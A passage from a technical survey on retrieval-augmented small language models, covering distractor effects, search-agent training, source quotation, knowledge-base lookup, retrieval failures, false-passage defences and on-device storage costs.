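Two other studies supplied passages known to be relevant. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma, 2025) used the paragraphs that human annotators had marked as answering each Natural Questions item. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) used short snippets cut from around each answer in SQuAD, whose questions were written about particular Wikipedia paragraphs. The table compares exact-match scores on all questions, known and unknown together. The Pandey scores are averages of the two groups, weighted by size.

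| Study | Model | Passages supplied | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | One that contains the answer's words | 13.0 |
| Pandey | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | One that contains the answer's words | 18.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Three from a search of all Wikipedia | 34.8 |
| Kotoge and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | The annotated paragraph | 38.6 |
| Repantis and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | A 50-word snippet around the answer | 51.5 |
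| Repantis and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | The same snippet among 19 distractors | 22.0 |

The question sets differ, and SQuAD is the easiest because its questions often share words with the passage. Still, a model with half a billion parameters read supporting paragraphs twice as well as a model six times its size read "oracle" passages, which is good evidence that many of the oracle passages were faulty.

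Repantis and colleagues do agree with Pandey that extra passages hurt. Their distractors were real snippets that ranked high for the question but didn't contain the answer. To find out whether the harm came from the snippets' similarity to the question or from the added length, they replaced 15 of the 19 with snippets that had little to do with the question. The exact-match score rose only from 22.0% to 26.5%, so most of the loss came from something other than similarity. The share of replies that contained the answer somewhere rose by 9 points, from 58%. The gap between that 58% and the 22.0% exact-match score shows how many correct answers strict scoring can miss in a model this small.

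How much distractors lower the score also depends on how the system splits text into passages. Using 80-word snippets, the same model scored 31.0% with the right snippet alone and 29.5% with 19 distractors added.

None of these other studies separated questions the model could already answer from those it couldn't, so they don't contradict the finding that passages turn many correct answers into wrong ones. The size of that harm is uncertain, but the earlier Co-LMLM result gives independent reason to expect some. The evidence suggests that an ordinary model with 1 to 3 billion parameters can use a good passage perhaps a third to a half of the time under strict scoring, and that it does worse as more passages are added. That isn't good enough for a model that relies on passages for all its facts, so developers add training in reading and searching.

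### Fine-tuning with distractors

RAFT, which Zhang, Patil and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual starting point for this kind of training. It fine-tunes a model on questions that come with a document containing the answer and several distractor documents, so that the model learns to pick out the useful one. Some examples leave out the useful document, which pushes the model to memorise the answer. That suits a model that serves one fixed collection of documents, but if the model is supposed to keep facts out of its weights, the target answer in those examples should be a refusal or another search.

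The choice of distractors seems to matter. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with deliberately misleading passages scored higher on TriviaQA and another question set than versions fine-tuned with ordinary search results or without distractors. But for most models and question sets, training worked best with the same kind of passages that appeared in the test. The safest choice is therefore to train on what the finished system's own search program returns, with some harder cases mixed in.

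### Reinforcement learning with a search engine

Fine-tuning needs someone to write good examples, whereas *Search-R1*, the method by Jin and colleagues mentioned earlier, needs only questions and their answers. The model receives a question and an instruction to reason before it acts. When it writes a query between two search markers, a program pauses it, inserts the three best passages and lets it continue. The model can take up to four actions. It gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise.

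Jin and colleagues trained for 500 updates on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives exact-match scores for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the plain-retrieval column, the chat model gets three passages and no further training.

| Question set | Plain retrieval | Search-R1, from the chat model | Search-R1, from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.8 | 34.1 | 40.6 |
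| TriviaQA | 54.4 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| PopQA | 38.7 | 37.8 | 43.5 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 32.4 | 28.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 22.6 | 31.9 | 27.3 |
| MuSiQue | 4.7 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Bamboogle | 8.0 | 26.4 | 8.8 |

The chat model gained nothing on single-fact questions and a great deal on questions that need several documents. The base model, which had not been fine-tuned before this training, showed nearly the opposite pattern. Each column is a single run, so the contrast may be partly chance, but it suggests that this training may not improve reading and multi-step searching together.

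Part of the improvement over closed-book answers comes from training rather than search. When Jin and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter models similar training without a search engine, their average score rose from 13.4% to about 22.5%. The models must have learned to recall more of what they knew or to phrase it in a form that counts as correct under exact match.

This method is harder to apply to a smaller model, because a model that almost never answers correctly gets almost no reward. Kotoge and colleagues started from a half-billion-parameter chat model that averaged 0.6% on the same seven question sets when it had to do its own searching. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average to 23.8%. They then added a teacher, the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, and first trained the small model to match the teacher's words and probabilities on questions the teacher answered correctly.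 During reinforcement learning, a right answer still received a reward of 1, but a wrong one received a penalty that grew with the distance between the two models' probabilities. With the teacher, the small model averaged 32.9%, close to the teacher's 35.3%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a teacher eight times its size went from 3.9% to 38.9%.

After training, the half-billion-parameter model's first query retrieved a passage containing the answer for 68.2% of Natural Questions items, the same rate as the teacher's. In a separate test that supplied the annotated paragraph, the model answered 56.5% correctly, up from 38.6% before training. Multiplying the two rates gives 38.5%, close to the model's actual score of 37.8% with live search. For the teacher, the product is 40% and the actual score 36.5%. The small model loses more answers in reading than in searching.

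Longer reasoning before answering didn't reliably help the models use the passage. The untrained half-billion-parameter model fell from 38.6% to 3.4% when the format allowed an extra reasoning step after the passage, and even the teacher lost about three points.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a newer chat model with 800 million parameters, without a teacher and only on MuSiQue questions. In the best run, its average score over seven question sets rose from 9.2% to 35.2%, though it had trained on only one of them. A full run cost $120 to $140 in rented computing.

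They found that giving partial credit worked better than rewarding only exact matches. They compared an exact-match reward with one based on the share of words in common with the reference answer, and with a variant of the word-overlap reward that also gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. After up to 180 updates, averaged over three runs each, the two partial-credit rewards reached 30.5% and 30.7%, and exact match reached 27.1%. The training program samples five attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They explain the gap by what happens when all five attempts are wrong. Exact match gives them all 0, so the model learns nothing from the question, while partial credit can still score a near miss above nonsense.

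Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how often whole groups tied, so the explanation is plausible but untested. They also did only three runs per reward, and they chose the best saved version of each model using the same questions they used to report its score, which inflates all the figures somewhat. Their clearest evidence is that models trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of the questions that needed several documents, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the other two rewards.

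Replacing a long default prompt with a short message raised the untrained model's exact-match score 6.6-fold, and further rewording raised it about another 1.7-fold. An untrained small model's score depends heavily on the prompt, so a poorly prompted baseline can make any training method look good.

A reward for answers alone may even work against accuracy. Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 2.2 million questions, most of them with context, and rewarded it for word overlap with the reference answer. With another model as judge, its replies scored 0.681 for faithfulness to the passages, against 0.639 for the untrained chat model, but 0.541 against 0.636 for correctness. The untrained model also had the better average over four criteria, at 0.684 to 0.654. (They suspect that the judge favours longer replies, which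 would help the untrained model.)

The model cites passages in 42.4% of its replies, which the paper describes as emergent because the reward has no term for citation. But 36.9% of the training examples contain citations, so rewarding similarity to the reference answers also rewards citing to some extent.

### Training a small model to quote

Pleias, the company behind the SYNTH corpus, trained two models to include literal quotations from their sources in their answers. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, which have 350 million and about 1 billion parameters. The team continued the pretraining of two existing base models on 3.1 million synthetic examples (about 9.5 billion tokens), far more text than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

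To make each example, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model read a random excerpt and wrote a question that the excerpt answers. BM25 then used that question to search a pool of 100,000 excerpts (500,000 for Wikipedia) for realistic passages to accompany the original. Another Gemma model wrote out a fixed sequence of steps: analyse the question, analyse the sources, judge whether they are sufficient, draft and answer.

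Langlais and colleagues then made the examples harder in several ways:

- They varied the number of sources from one to ten. An early version that always trained on the same number did badly with fewer, and sometimes invented the missing ones.
- They shuffled the order of the sources in half of the examples, because the useful excerpt usually came first.
- They swapped the question for an unrelated one in about 5% of the examples, so that the right response was a refusal.
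- They translated either the question or some of the sources in another 10%.

On HotpotQA and a similar set, both models beat others with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and on HotpotQA they were comparable with the best models of 4 to 8 billion. A Gemma model graded the answers, which avoids the problems of exact-match scoring. The 350-million-parameter model fully or partly solved 407 of the 864 questions that a 7-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model both failed. The distractors in these sets are often unrelated to the question, so they are easier to rule out than the near misses a real search returns.

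Quotations let a reader check an answer, but an answer can quote its source accurately and still be wrong. Langlais and colleagues present an Italian example as a success. The question asks who first recorded the song that replaced "If You've Got Trouble" in the Beatles' film *Help!*. According to the sources, the song was "Act Naturally", first recorded by Buck Owens. The model's answer names Lennon and McCartney, yet accurately quotes the sentence about Buck Owens as support. A program that only checks quotations against sources would pass this answer, so a builder also has to check that each claim follows from its quotation.

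The model's refusals are also only partly reliable. When the sources discuss the chess player Magnus Carlsen but don't mention his wife, the model tends to answer a question about her with his general biography. Training on sources paired with unrelated questions doesn't teach a model to refuse when a relevant source lacks the fact the question asks for.

### Training on a fixed knowledge base

Builders who already have their facts in a database can fine-tune an ordinary model to query it, as Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) do in *KARLA*. This is similar to the lookup models of Zhao and colleagues, but it starts from a finished model instead of a new pretraining run. The main test in *KARLA* uses YAGO, an open database with 109 million facts such as (Paris, population, 2,047,602).

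They picked groups of about seven facts on one subject, so that each of YAGO's 99 useful relations came up at least 1,000 times. GPT-5 mini then wrote an encyclopedia-style paragraph about each group, with the database queries included in the text. This produced about 37,000 paragraphs of some 250 tokens each, a very small corpus for this field. Each relation has its own marker, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist. The database returns the value and a short description, and the training loss excludes both. In 10% of queries, they replaced the result with a failure marker. The earlier lookup models were not trained on failed queries.

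The table gives scores for the two smallest Qwen3 models. "Facts in the prompt" means the untuned model received everything the database holds about the subject.

| Setup | PopQA, rare subjects: 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | FActScore: 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.4 | 22.3 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Facts in the prompt | 54.5 | 55.0 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| KARLA | 78.6 | 79.0 | 53.0 | 53.7 |
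| KARLA without descriptions | 56.0 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 33.8 |
| KARLA, every query fails | 17.7 | 21.1 | 23.2 | 29.1 |

Model size makes little difference on PopQA when the facts come from outside. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.6%, only two points above the smallest. Crespin and colleagues write that KARLA beats putting the facts in the prompt on both tests, but on the biographies it scores slightly lower at three of the four sizes.

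The lead on PopQA may also be inflated. The questions use exact Wikipedia titles in place of ambiguous names, and the system adds a description to each name in the prompt. A description such as "Indian screenwriter" would answer a question about someone's occupation without any query. Without descriptions, the smallest model barely outperforms putting facts in the prompt.

The test with altered facts is more convincing. It gave each of 400 subjects all the facts of another subject of the same type, so that Paris might take its population and area from London. The 4-billion-parameter KARLA model gave the altered fact 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the original model with the altered facts in its prompt. For the most famous quarter of the subjects, the figures were 95.6% and 77.8%. Memorised facts interfere most with reading on the subjects the model knows best, and inserting a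 query's result directly into the sentence largely avoids this.

KARLA doesn't generalise to new relations (kinds of fact) without more training. When Crespin and colleagues used only 100 examples per relation, the model's queries were almost never right. Accuracy jumped at 500 examples and levelled off at 1,000. KARLA also needs a second model to resolve ambiguous names, such as which Paris the user means. These requirements are acceptable for a product catalogue or a drug database, but a builder needs free-text search for open questions.

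### Which grounded examples to include

Developers can give a model a head start in pretraining. Cohen and colleagues' placeholder models read passages better than their twins, and Ponkshe and colleagues' search-pretrained models kept a small lead after fine-tuning. Neither removes the need for grounded examples afterwards. The experiments above support the following mixture for a model of 1 to 3 billion parameters:

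- **Real search results.** Most examples should use the finished system's own search program and passage length, with one to ten passages in varying order. The passage given as evidence must actually support the answer, so containing the right words isn't enough.
- **Questions the model already answers correctly, with unhelpful passages.** Without these, training does nothing to reduce the harm that Pandey measured. The builder has to choose the target. Crespin and colleagues let the model fall back on memory after a failed query, and Langlais and colleagues train it to refuse. A system that promises grounded answers should refuse or label the answer as unsourced.
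- **Passages that contradict memory.** Examples with altered facts about famous subjects teach the model to follow the text where its memory is strongest.
- **Questions that need a second search.** The model has to use a name from the first result in its next query. Jayadas and colleagues found that failing to identify this linking name was the most common remaining error in the attempts they inspected.
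- **Missing answers.** The 5% to 10% used so far is a starting point, and it should include passages on the right subject that lack the fact in question.
- **Short answers with short quotations.** A program can check the quotation, and a larger model can check that the answer follows from it.

Loss masking should cover the passages in all of these. It raised the average of Jin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model from 26.2% to 30.3%. A builder can then use reinforcement learning with a partial-credit reward. After each stage, the builder can split new questions into known and unknown again to see whether the gain rose, the harm fell or both.

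## Testing what happens when retrieval fails

Some lookups will fail even after this training, and a model with few stored facts has little to fall back on. A lookup can fail at five points, and each failure shows up differently in the system's log.

| Failure | How it shows | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't search | The log has an answer but no query | Ask about things the model can't have learned, such as events after its training ended, and count the searches |
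| It searches badly | The log has queries, but no result contains the answer | Swap in a larger model's queries and see whether the search now finds the answer |
| The search returns nothing useful | The results are about the right subject but lack the fact | Remove every passage that contains the answer, keep the near misses and count the refusals |
| The model misreads the passage | The answer is in the prompt, but the reply is wrong | Supply a passage that clearly supports the answer |
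| The model accepts a false passage | The reply repeats an error from the page | Change the answer in a supporting passage and count the replies that repeat the change |

To test what happens when retrieval fails, a builder needs a complete log, which commercial systems don't always provide. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a study of when commercial models choose to search, the signal meant to mark a search by Gemini 2.5 Flash was on in all 400 runs, so it couldn't be used to tell whether the model had searched.

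### How reliable the search has to be

Let r be the chance that the system makes a search and finds the answer, u the chance that the model then uses it, and f the model's closed-book accuracy the rest of the time. Then

accuracy = r × u + (1 − r) × f.

Keeping facts out of the weights lowers f. To break even, the model has to get better at using what the search finds:

required rise in u = fall in f × (1 − r) ÷ r.

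If f falls from 0.35 to 0.04 and r is 0.7, u must rise by 0.31 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 13 points. The required rise is about 3 points if r is 0.9 and 31 points if r is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, although the two values of f are close to the closed-book scores of Cohen and colleagues' ordinary and placeholder models on LAMA.

The real requirement is probably lower, because searches tend to fail on rare subjects, which an ordinary small model doesn't remember either. For example, none of Pandey's search methods found an answer to any of 500 PopQA questions in an index of 500,000 passages. If the ordinary model's f on such questions is 0.15, as Mallen and colleagues measured for a 6-billion-parameter model on PopQA's least popular subjects, the required rise at r = 0.7 is only about 5 points. Unhelpful passages also make the model miss some answers it remembers, which lowers f further.

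The formula also treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad, which few users would. With r at 0.7, if the models always answer, failed searches lead to wrong answers on 19.5% of all questions for the model with f = 0.35 and 28.8% for the model with f = 0.04. If the second model declines whenever the search fails, it avoids all of those wrong answers and loses only 1.2 points of accuracy. Learning to decline is therefore more important for a model without facts, which also loses less accuracy by doing so.

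### Whether the model searches at all

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a reason to doubt Karpathy's expectation that a small model will know when it doesn't know. Without web access, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 91.4% wrongly, so it declined only about 2% of them. The larger gpt-oss-120b got 16.8% right and 78.2% wrong. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the smaller model declined about 31% of the questions, but it still got 53.2% wrong and only 15.5% right.

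The card states that browsing tends to reduce such errors but gives no figures for these two models with browsing on. OpenAI does give such figures for some of its closed models. On FActScore, seven models had error rates from 3.7% to 37.7% with browsing off. With browsing on, OpenAI reports rates from 1.0% to 5.7%, but for only five models, so the drop in the highest rate may be partly due to which models it left out.

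Small models also search less than large ones, although they have more to look up. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, counted 1.72 searches per HotpotQA question for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.02 for Qwen3-32B. When asked which country the director of *The Great Silence* was born in, the small model wrote that it needed to search but didn't, and named the wrong director. Its reasoning then described the right one, Sergio Corbucci, who was born in Italy, as sounding Spanish.

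The team first trained the small model on the large model's successful transcripts. This barely helped, because the large model sometimes answers from memory, and a small model that copies this habit doesn't know the facts. They then told the large model to act as if it knew nothing about the world, and kept only the transcripts in which it looked up every fact.

| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA score (word overlap with the right answer) |
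|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 1.72 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on ordinary transcripts | 1.89 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on always-search transcripts | 2.47 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.02 | 60.3 |

The small model came within three points of one nearly 20 times its size. But in every case, Qwen3-32B condensed the search results before they were passed to the searching model. A phone couldn't run Qwen3-32B, and a small model given the raw passages would probably do worse.

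Liu and colleagues then tested whether the small model could safely skip some searches. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal calculations to estimate the chance that it can answer a query from memory. When the 32-billion-parameter model answered its most confident 5% of queries from memory, it lost 0.3 points. Two small models that had gone through always-search training lost 4.8 and 9.0 points. At 10% of queries, the large model lost 0.6 points and the small ones lost about 15.

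Liu and colleagues conclude that small models should always search, but their test exaggerates the problem. The model that lost 9 points makes 2.84 searches per question, so failures in 5% of its queries can affect at most 14% of the questions. At its average score, it would earn about 8 points on those questions, so it must have got nearly all of them wrong. Training had taught these models never to answer from memory, and Liu and colleagues don't report the same test for an untrained small model. Always searching is still the safer default, as in the design of *Evolve*, and it fits the gains Feldman and colleagues got from forcing lookups.

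Larger commercial models have a related problem. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, GPT-5 mini and Grok correctly answered 84% to 86% of questions outside their knowledge when they searched, but another model often chose "not enough information" without calling the search tool that could have supplied the missing information. A builder should count such replies separately, since they look like good refusals in an accuracy table.

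### Queries that miss

A model that does search can still write a poor query. In a French trivia test in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), web search raised Qwen3.5-9B from 47% to 79% but Llama-3.1-8B only from 51% to 63%. Both used the same search engine and scored about the same without it. The paper suggests that the difference comes from how well each model writes queries, and that newer models have more training in using tools.

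In *Lucy*, Dao, Vu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to search the web. It scored 78.3% on SimpleQA, compared with about 2% for an ordinary model of that size without lookup. A 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with web access scored 78.2%, so search seems to matter far more than model size for single obscure facts. However, SimpleQA's answers are public, so a live search may sometimes find the test itself.

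Some of Lucy's failures happened because the model knew too little about the subject to write a query that would find the information, even though it was online. It then kept searching from a wrong assumption. Longer reasoning didn't help Lucy, but Dao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model corrected itself more often. Gu and colleagues measured the same disadvantage of missing knowledge in their invented world. Seeing it in a model of the size considered here is another reason to leave a small set of well-connected facts in the weights.

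Liu and colleagues estimated how much a small model could gain from better searching. They took 926 questions that the 32-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and gave the large model's evidence to the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which got 74.7% right. They compare this with 47.9% when the small model searched for itself, but that figure includes questions the large model got wrong, so some of the gap exists because the 926 questions are easier.

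Training can also teach a small model to recover from a failed search. *Think Before You Retrieve* (2025) reports that models with 350 million to 1.2 billion parameters learned to detect the failure and redirect the search. When Liu and colleagues made 10% of searches return nothing, their untrained small model lost 12.1 points and their always-search models lost about 2. A program should still cap the number of attempts, because *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at about seven searches and then declined.

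### Relevant passages that lack the answer

A failed search usually returns a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave its name to the "Page Not Found" error. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant, but it doesn't mention CERN, the answer.

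*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this distinction into a test. Context is sufficient if someone could use it to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. The answer needn't be true, so a program can apply the test without knowing the right answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

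Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched theirs 93% of the time. Checking only whether the context contained the words of the right answer matched their labels 81% of the time, so oracle passages chosen that way may be unreliable.

The smallest model in this comparison was Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters. With sufficient context, it answered 71.4% of the questions correctly and 25.4% wrongly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84.1% correctly and 14.3% wrongly. With insufficient context, Gemma answered 34.6% wrongly and declined 55.8%, while Gemini answered 40.4% wrongly and declined 50.0%. The larger model answered more accurately when the context was sufficient, but it was no better at declining when the context was insufficient. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so the gap between the two models on those questions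 means little.

Gemma did much worse with long contexts. On MuSiQue questions whose 20 snippets were sufficient to answer them, Gemma got 23.3% right and Gemini got 83.4%. On HotpotQA, where each question came with five passages, Gemma got 64.1% and Gemini got 67.5%.

Unhelpful text can also be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context, which may be harder, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise. A passage on the right subject seems to make a model answer when it would otherwise have declined.

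*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions. Larger models weren't better at declining to answer, and methods that improved reasoning made models decline less often when they should have. That is a concern for a cognitive core, which developers train mainly to reason. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found the opposite fault in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which often declined when the passages did contain the answer. A test for refusals therefore needs answerable questions too.

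### Passages that contradict memory, and passages that are false

Researchers have disagreed about whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it has learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to differences in the passages used. In a 2021 experiment that only swapped names in a text, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, they followed the text 96% of the time when the passages were fluent and coherent. Most web pages are also fluent, including those that contain false information.

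Whether a model should follow the retrieved text depends on the task. Someone who asks what a contract states wants its wording, even if it is unusual, while someone who asks when a bridge opened wants the true date. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a contradictory passage lowered performance on every kind of task that required knowledge, and that the same passage could help with one task and harm another.

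Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave misleading passages to three chat models close to the sizes considered here, with 3.8, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages. In one version, all five ranked high in the search but lacked the answer. In another, one of the five had originally supported the right answer, but a program had replaced that answer with another name of the same type. For example, it replaced Tami Lynn, who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", with Anne Archer.

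The models were instructed to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 1% of questions. When one passage was false, they answered 41.6% on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were right. Telling the models to reason first about whether the evidence was sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. Setiawan's explanation is that the models were told to abstain when there wasn't enough information, and the false version contains enough.

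The 3.8-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of the altered Natural Questions items but only 13.6% of the HotpotQA ones. Setiawan suggests that changing one name in a question that needs several documents often breaks the link between them, which makes the change easier to detect. In a hand-checked sample, 13% of the swaps were visibly broken.

Setiawan counts any answer based on the altered passage as a failure, while Savkin and colleagues' de Gaulle test and Ponkshe and colleagues' edited-passage test count following the text as a success. Both views are reasonable, because when a model follows the text, a company can update an answer by editing one document, but a false web page can also change it.

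A model that stores few facts is also less able to detect an error. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a set of multilingual tests, accuracy under conflict was lowest where the model's stored facts were wrong in both languages. But in practice, memory gives ordinary small models little protection. Without passages, Setiawan's Llama model could answer about a third of the Natural Questions items used in the false-passage test. When a passage was false, only 4% of the answers it gave were right, so it was failing to use facts it had stored.

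Leaving facts out of pretraining therefore reduces a small model's protection less than it first appears, unless the system has an explicit check that draws on the model's memory. Who controls the documents matters more. A builder wants the model to follow a company's own manuals closely, but a system that reads the open web needs some other defence.

### Comparing the remedies

A second ranking step can move the most useful passages to the top, which helps when the answer is in the index but low in the results. Google added one to its retrieval service after the sufficient-context research. Ranking by relevance doesn't detect falsehood, because a passage with one altered name is as relevant as the original. To guard against that, the ranking has to include information about the publisher, such as whether it is on a list of approved sites. Langlais and colleagues built source ranking into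 their 350-million-parameter model, so a small model can attempt to rank by relevance itself.

If three unrelated sources agree and a fourth doesn't, a program can drop the fourth. *RAGSentinel* (2026) proposes a similar defence, which uses consensus to choose a trusted set of the retrieved documents and passes on only those. Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent, and an attacker can plant several that agree. Setiawan cites an attack that inserted five passages per question into a collection and succeeded more than 90% of the time. If a search returns five results, those passages could fill all five.

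This defence is also a poor fit for small models, which have difficulty reading many passages at once. One workaround is to run the model on each passage separately and combine the results, as the REPLUG method does. Joren and colleagues used REPLUG for their HotpotQA passages, though not as a defence against false ones.

Setiawan compared two verifiers that use the model's closed-book answer, the one it gives without the passages. The conflict check makes the model abstain if this answer differs from the one it took from the passages. The other uses a separate language-inference model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, to compare each passage with the closed-book answer. If the model declines to answer closed-book or has low confidence in that answer, both verifiers keep the answer from the passages.

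| Method | Questions answered when a passage is false (%) | Questions answered when all passages are good (%) | Right answers lost when all passages are good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0 (by definition) |
| Conflict check | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Language-inference check | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 |

Both checks stop most of the false answers, but they also reject many correct ones. The models' closed-book answers were right for only 12% of the questions in the false-passage test, so a disagreement usually meant that the closed-book answer was wrong. The checks stop working when a model remembers even less. The 3.8-billion-parameter model declined to answer 95% of HotpotQA questions closed-book, and the conflict check lowered its rate of answering from false passages only from 13.6% to 13.0%. A model pretrained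 without facts would have this problem on nearly every question.

A verifier that checks for missing evidence is more promising, because it needs no stored facts. Joren and colleagues combined a judgment of whether the context was sufficient with the model's confidence, and let the model answer only when the combined score passed a threshold. On HotpotQA, this raised Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10 points at the strictest settings. On MuSiQue, where Gemma's overall accuracy was only 18.4%, adding the sufficiency judgment did not help. The judge had 24 billion parameters, and the confidence estimate needed 20 sampled answers per question, so a phone would need a much smaller version of both.

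**Training on unanswerable questions.** Joren and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on 2,000 questions with passages. In one mixture, they changed the answer to "I don't know" for a fifth of the examples, all of which had insufficient context. The table gives results on MuSiQue, where over half of the questions had insufficient context.

| Model and training | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
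|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, untuned | 19.6 | 53.6 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 29.2 | 31.4 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuned with "I don't know" examples | 25.0 | 38.8 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion, untuned | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuned with "I don't know" examples | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 |

The refusals in the training data only partly undid the damage from fine-tuning, and both models gave more wrong answers than before. However, the experiment was small, and the team kept the version of each model with the most right answers, which favours versions that guess. Cohen and colleagues had more success when they taught their placeholder model to decline the questions it had got wrong. This suggests testing a model first and using the questions it gets wrong as refusal examples. None of this training would help when the retrieved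 passage is false, because a false passage looks like a good answer.

Karpathy's design includes passing hard questions to a larger model, and *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work in which small models learned when to ask a stronger one. Choosing which questions to pass on is difficult because a small model's confidence is a poor guide to what it knows. Signs from outside the model are probably better, such as a failed sufficiency check, two searches without a useful result, or sources that disagree.

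A larger model could also supply a closed-book answer that is usually right, which Setiawan's checks lack. It should answer before it sees the passages, because large models also follow fluent false text. The user gives up some privacy by using the larger model, and without a connection the small model can only decline to answer.

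## Counting the cost in storage, time and training

A builder can supply the facts a small model lacks by shipping a larger model that holds more of them, storing an index on the device, or sending queries to a remote search service. The first two options use the device's storage and memory. A remote service needs a connection and reveals the queries to whoever runs it. Models that learn to search during pretraining also cost more to train.

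### What fits on a device

Feldman and colleagues built two indexes for Co-LMLM, with about 240 million and 2.2 billion facts. Each fact needs a key, which for the 360-million-parameter model is a list of 960 numbers. At four bytes per number, the keys for Wikipedia alone would take about 920 GB, so the team compressed them by cutting each key into 240 pieces and replacing each piece with the position of its closest match in a short list.

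They label this setting PQ240 and don't give a size in bytes. Faiss, the search library they used, normally uses one byte per piece, which makes 240 bytes per key and about 58 GB in total. For the larger index, they cut each key into 96 pieces, which comes to 211 GB. Neither figure includes the text of the facts.

| What the device stores | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 360 million parameters at 16 bits | 0.7 GB | Calculated |
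| Weights, 3 billion parameters at 4 bits | 1.5 GB | Calculated |
| Weights, 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | Calculated |
| Wikipedia text for a BM25 search | About 18 GB, plus the word index | Estimated from 4 billion tokens |
| Co-LMLM index, Wikipedia | 58 GB | Calculated from the compression label |
| Co-LMLM index, Wikipedia and web pages | 211 GB | Calculated from the compression label |
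| Sphere's text for a BM25 search | 400 to 550 GB, plus the word index | Estimated from 906 million passages |

A private collection takes far less space. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android tablet. Its index of 87 medical guideline documents, split into 63,650 passages, takes 275 MB, while the weights of its 4-billion-parameter Gemma model take 3.66 GB.

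Working memory is scarcer than storage. *MobileRAG* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports that a Galaxy S24 phone has only 5 to 6 GB of memory left for apps after the operating system takes its share. A 3-billion-parameter model fits easily in that space and an 8-billion-parameter model barely fits, but both Co-LMLM indexes are far too large.

Park and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting the keys into clusters, keeping only the centre of each cluster in memory, and reading the promising clusters from flash storage for each query. Feldman's indexes already have 65,536 clusters, so a cluster in the Wikipedia index is less than 1 MB. A search that opened 50 of them would read about 44 MB, which a phone could manage. Nobody has reported trying this with Co-LMLM.

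### What the storage buys

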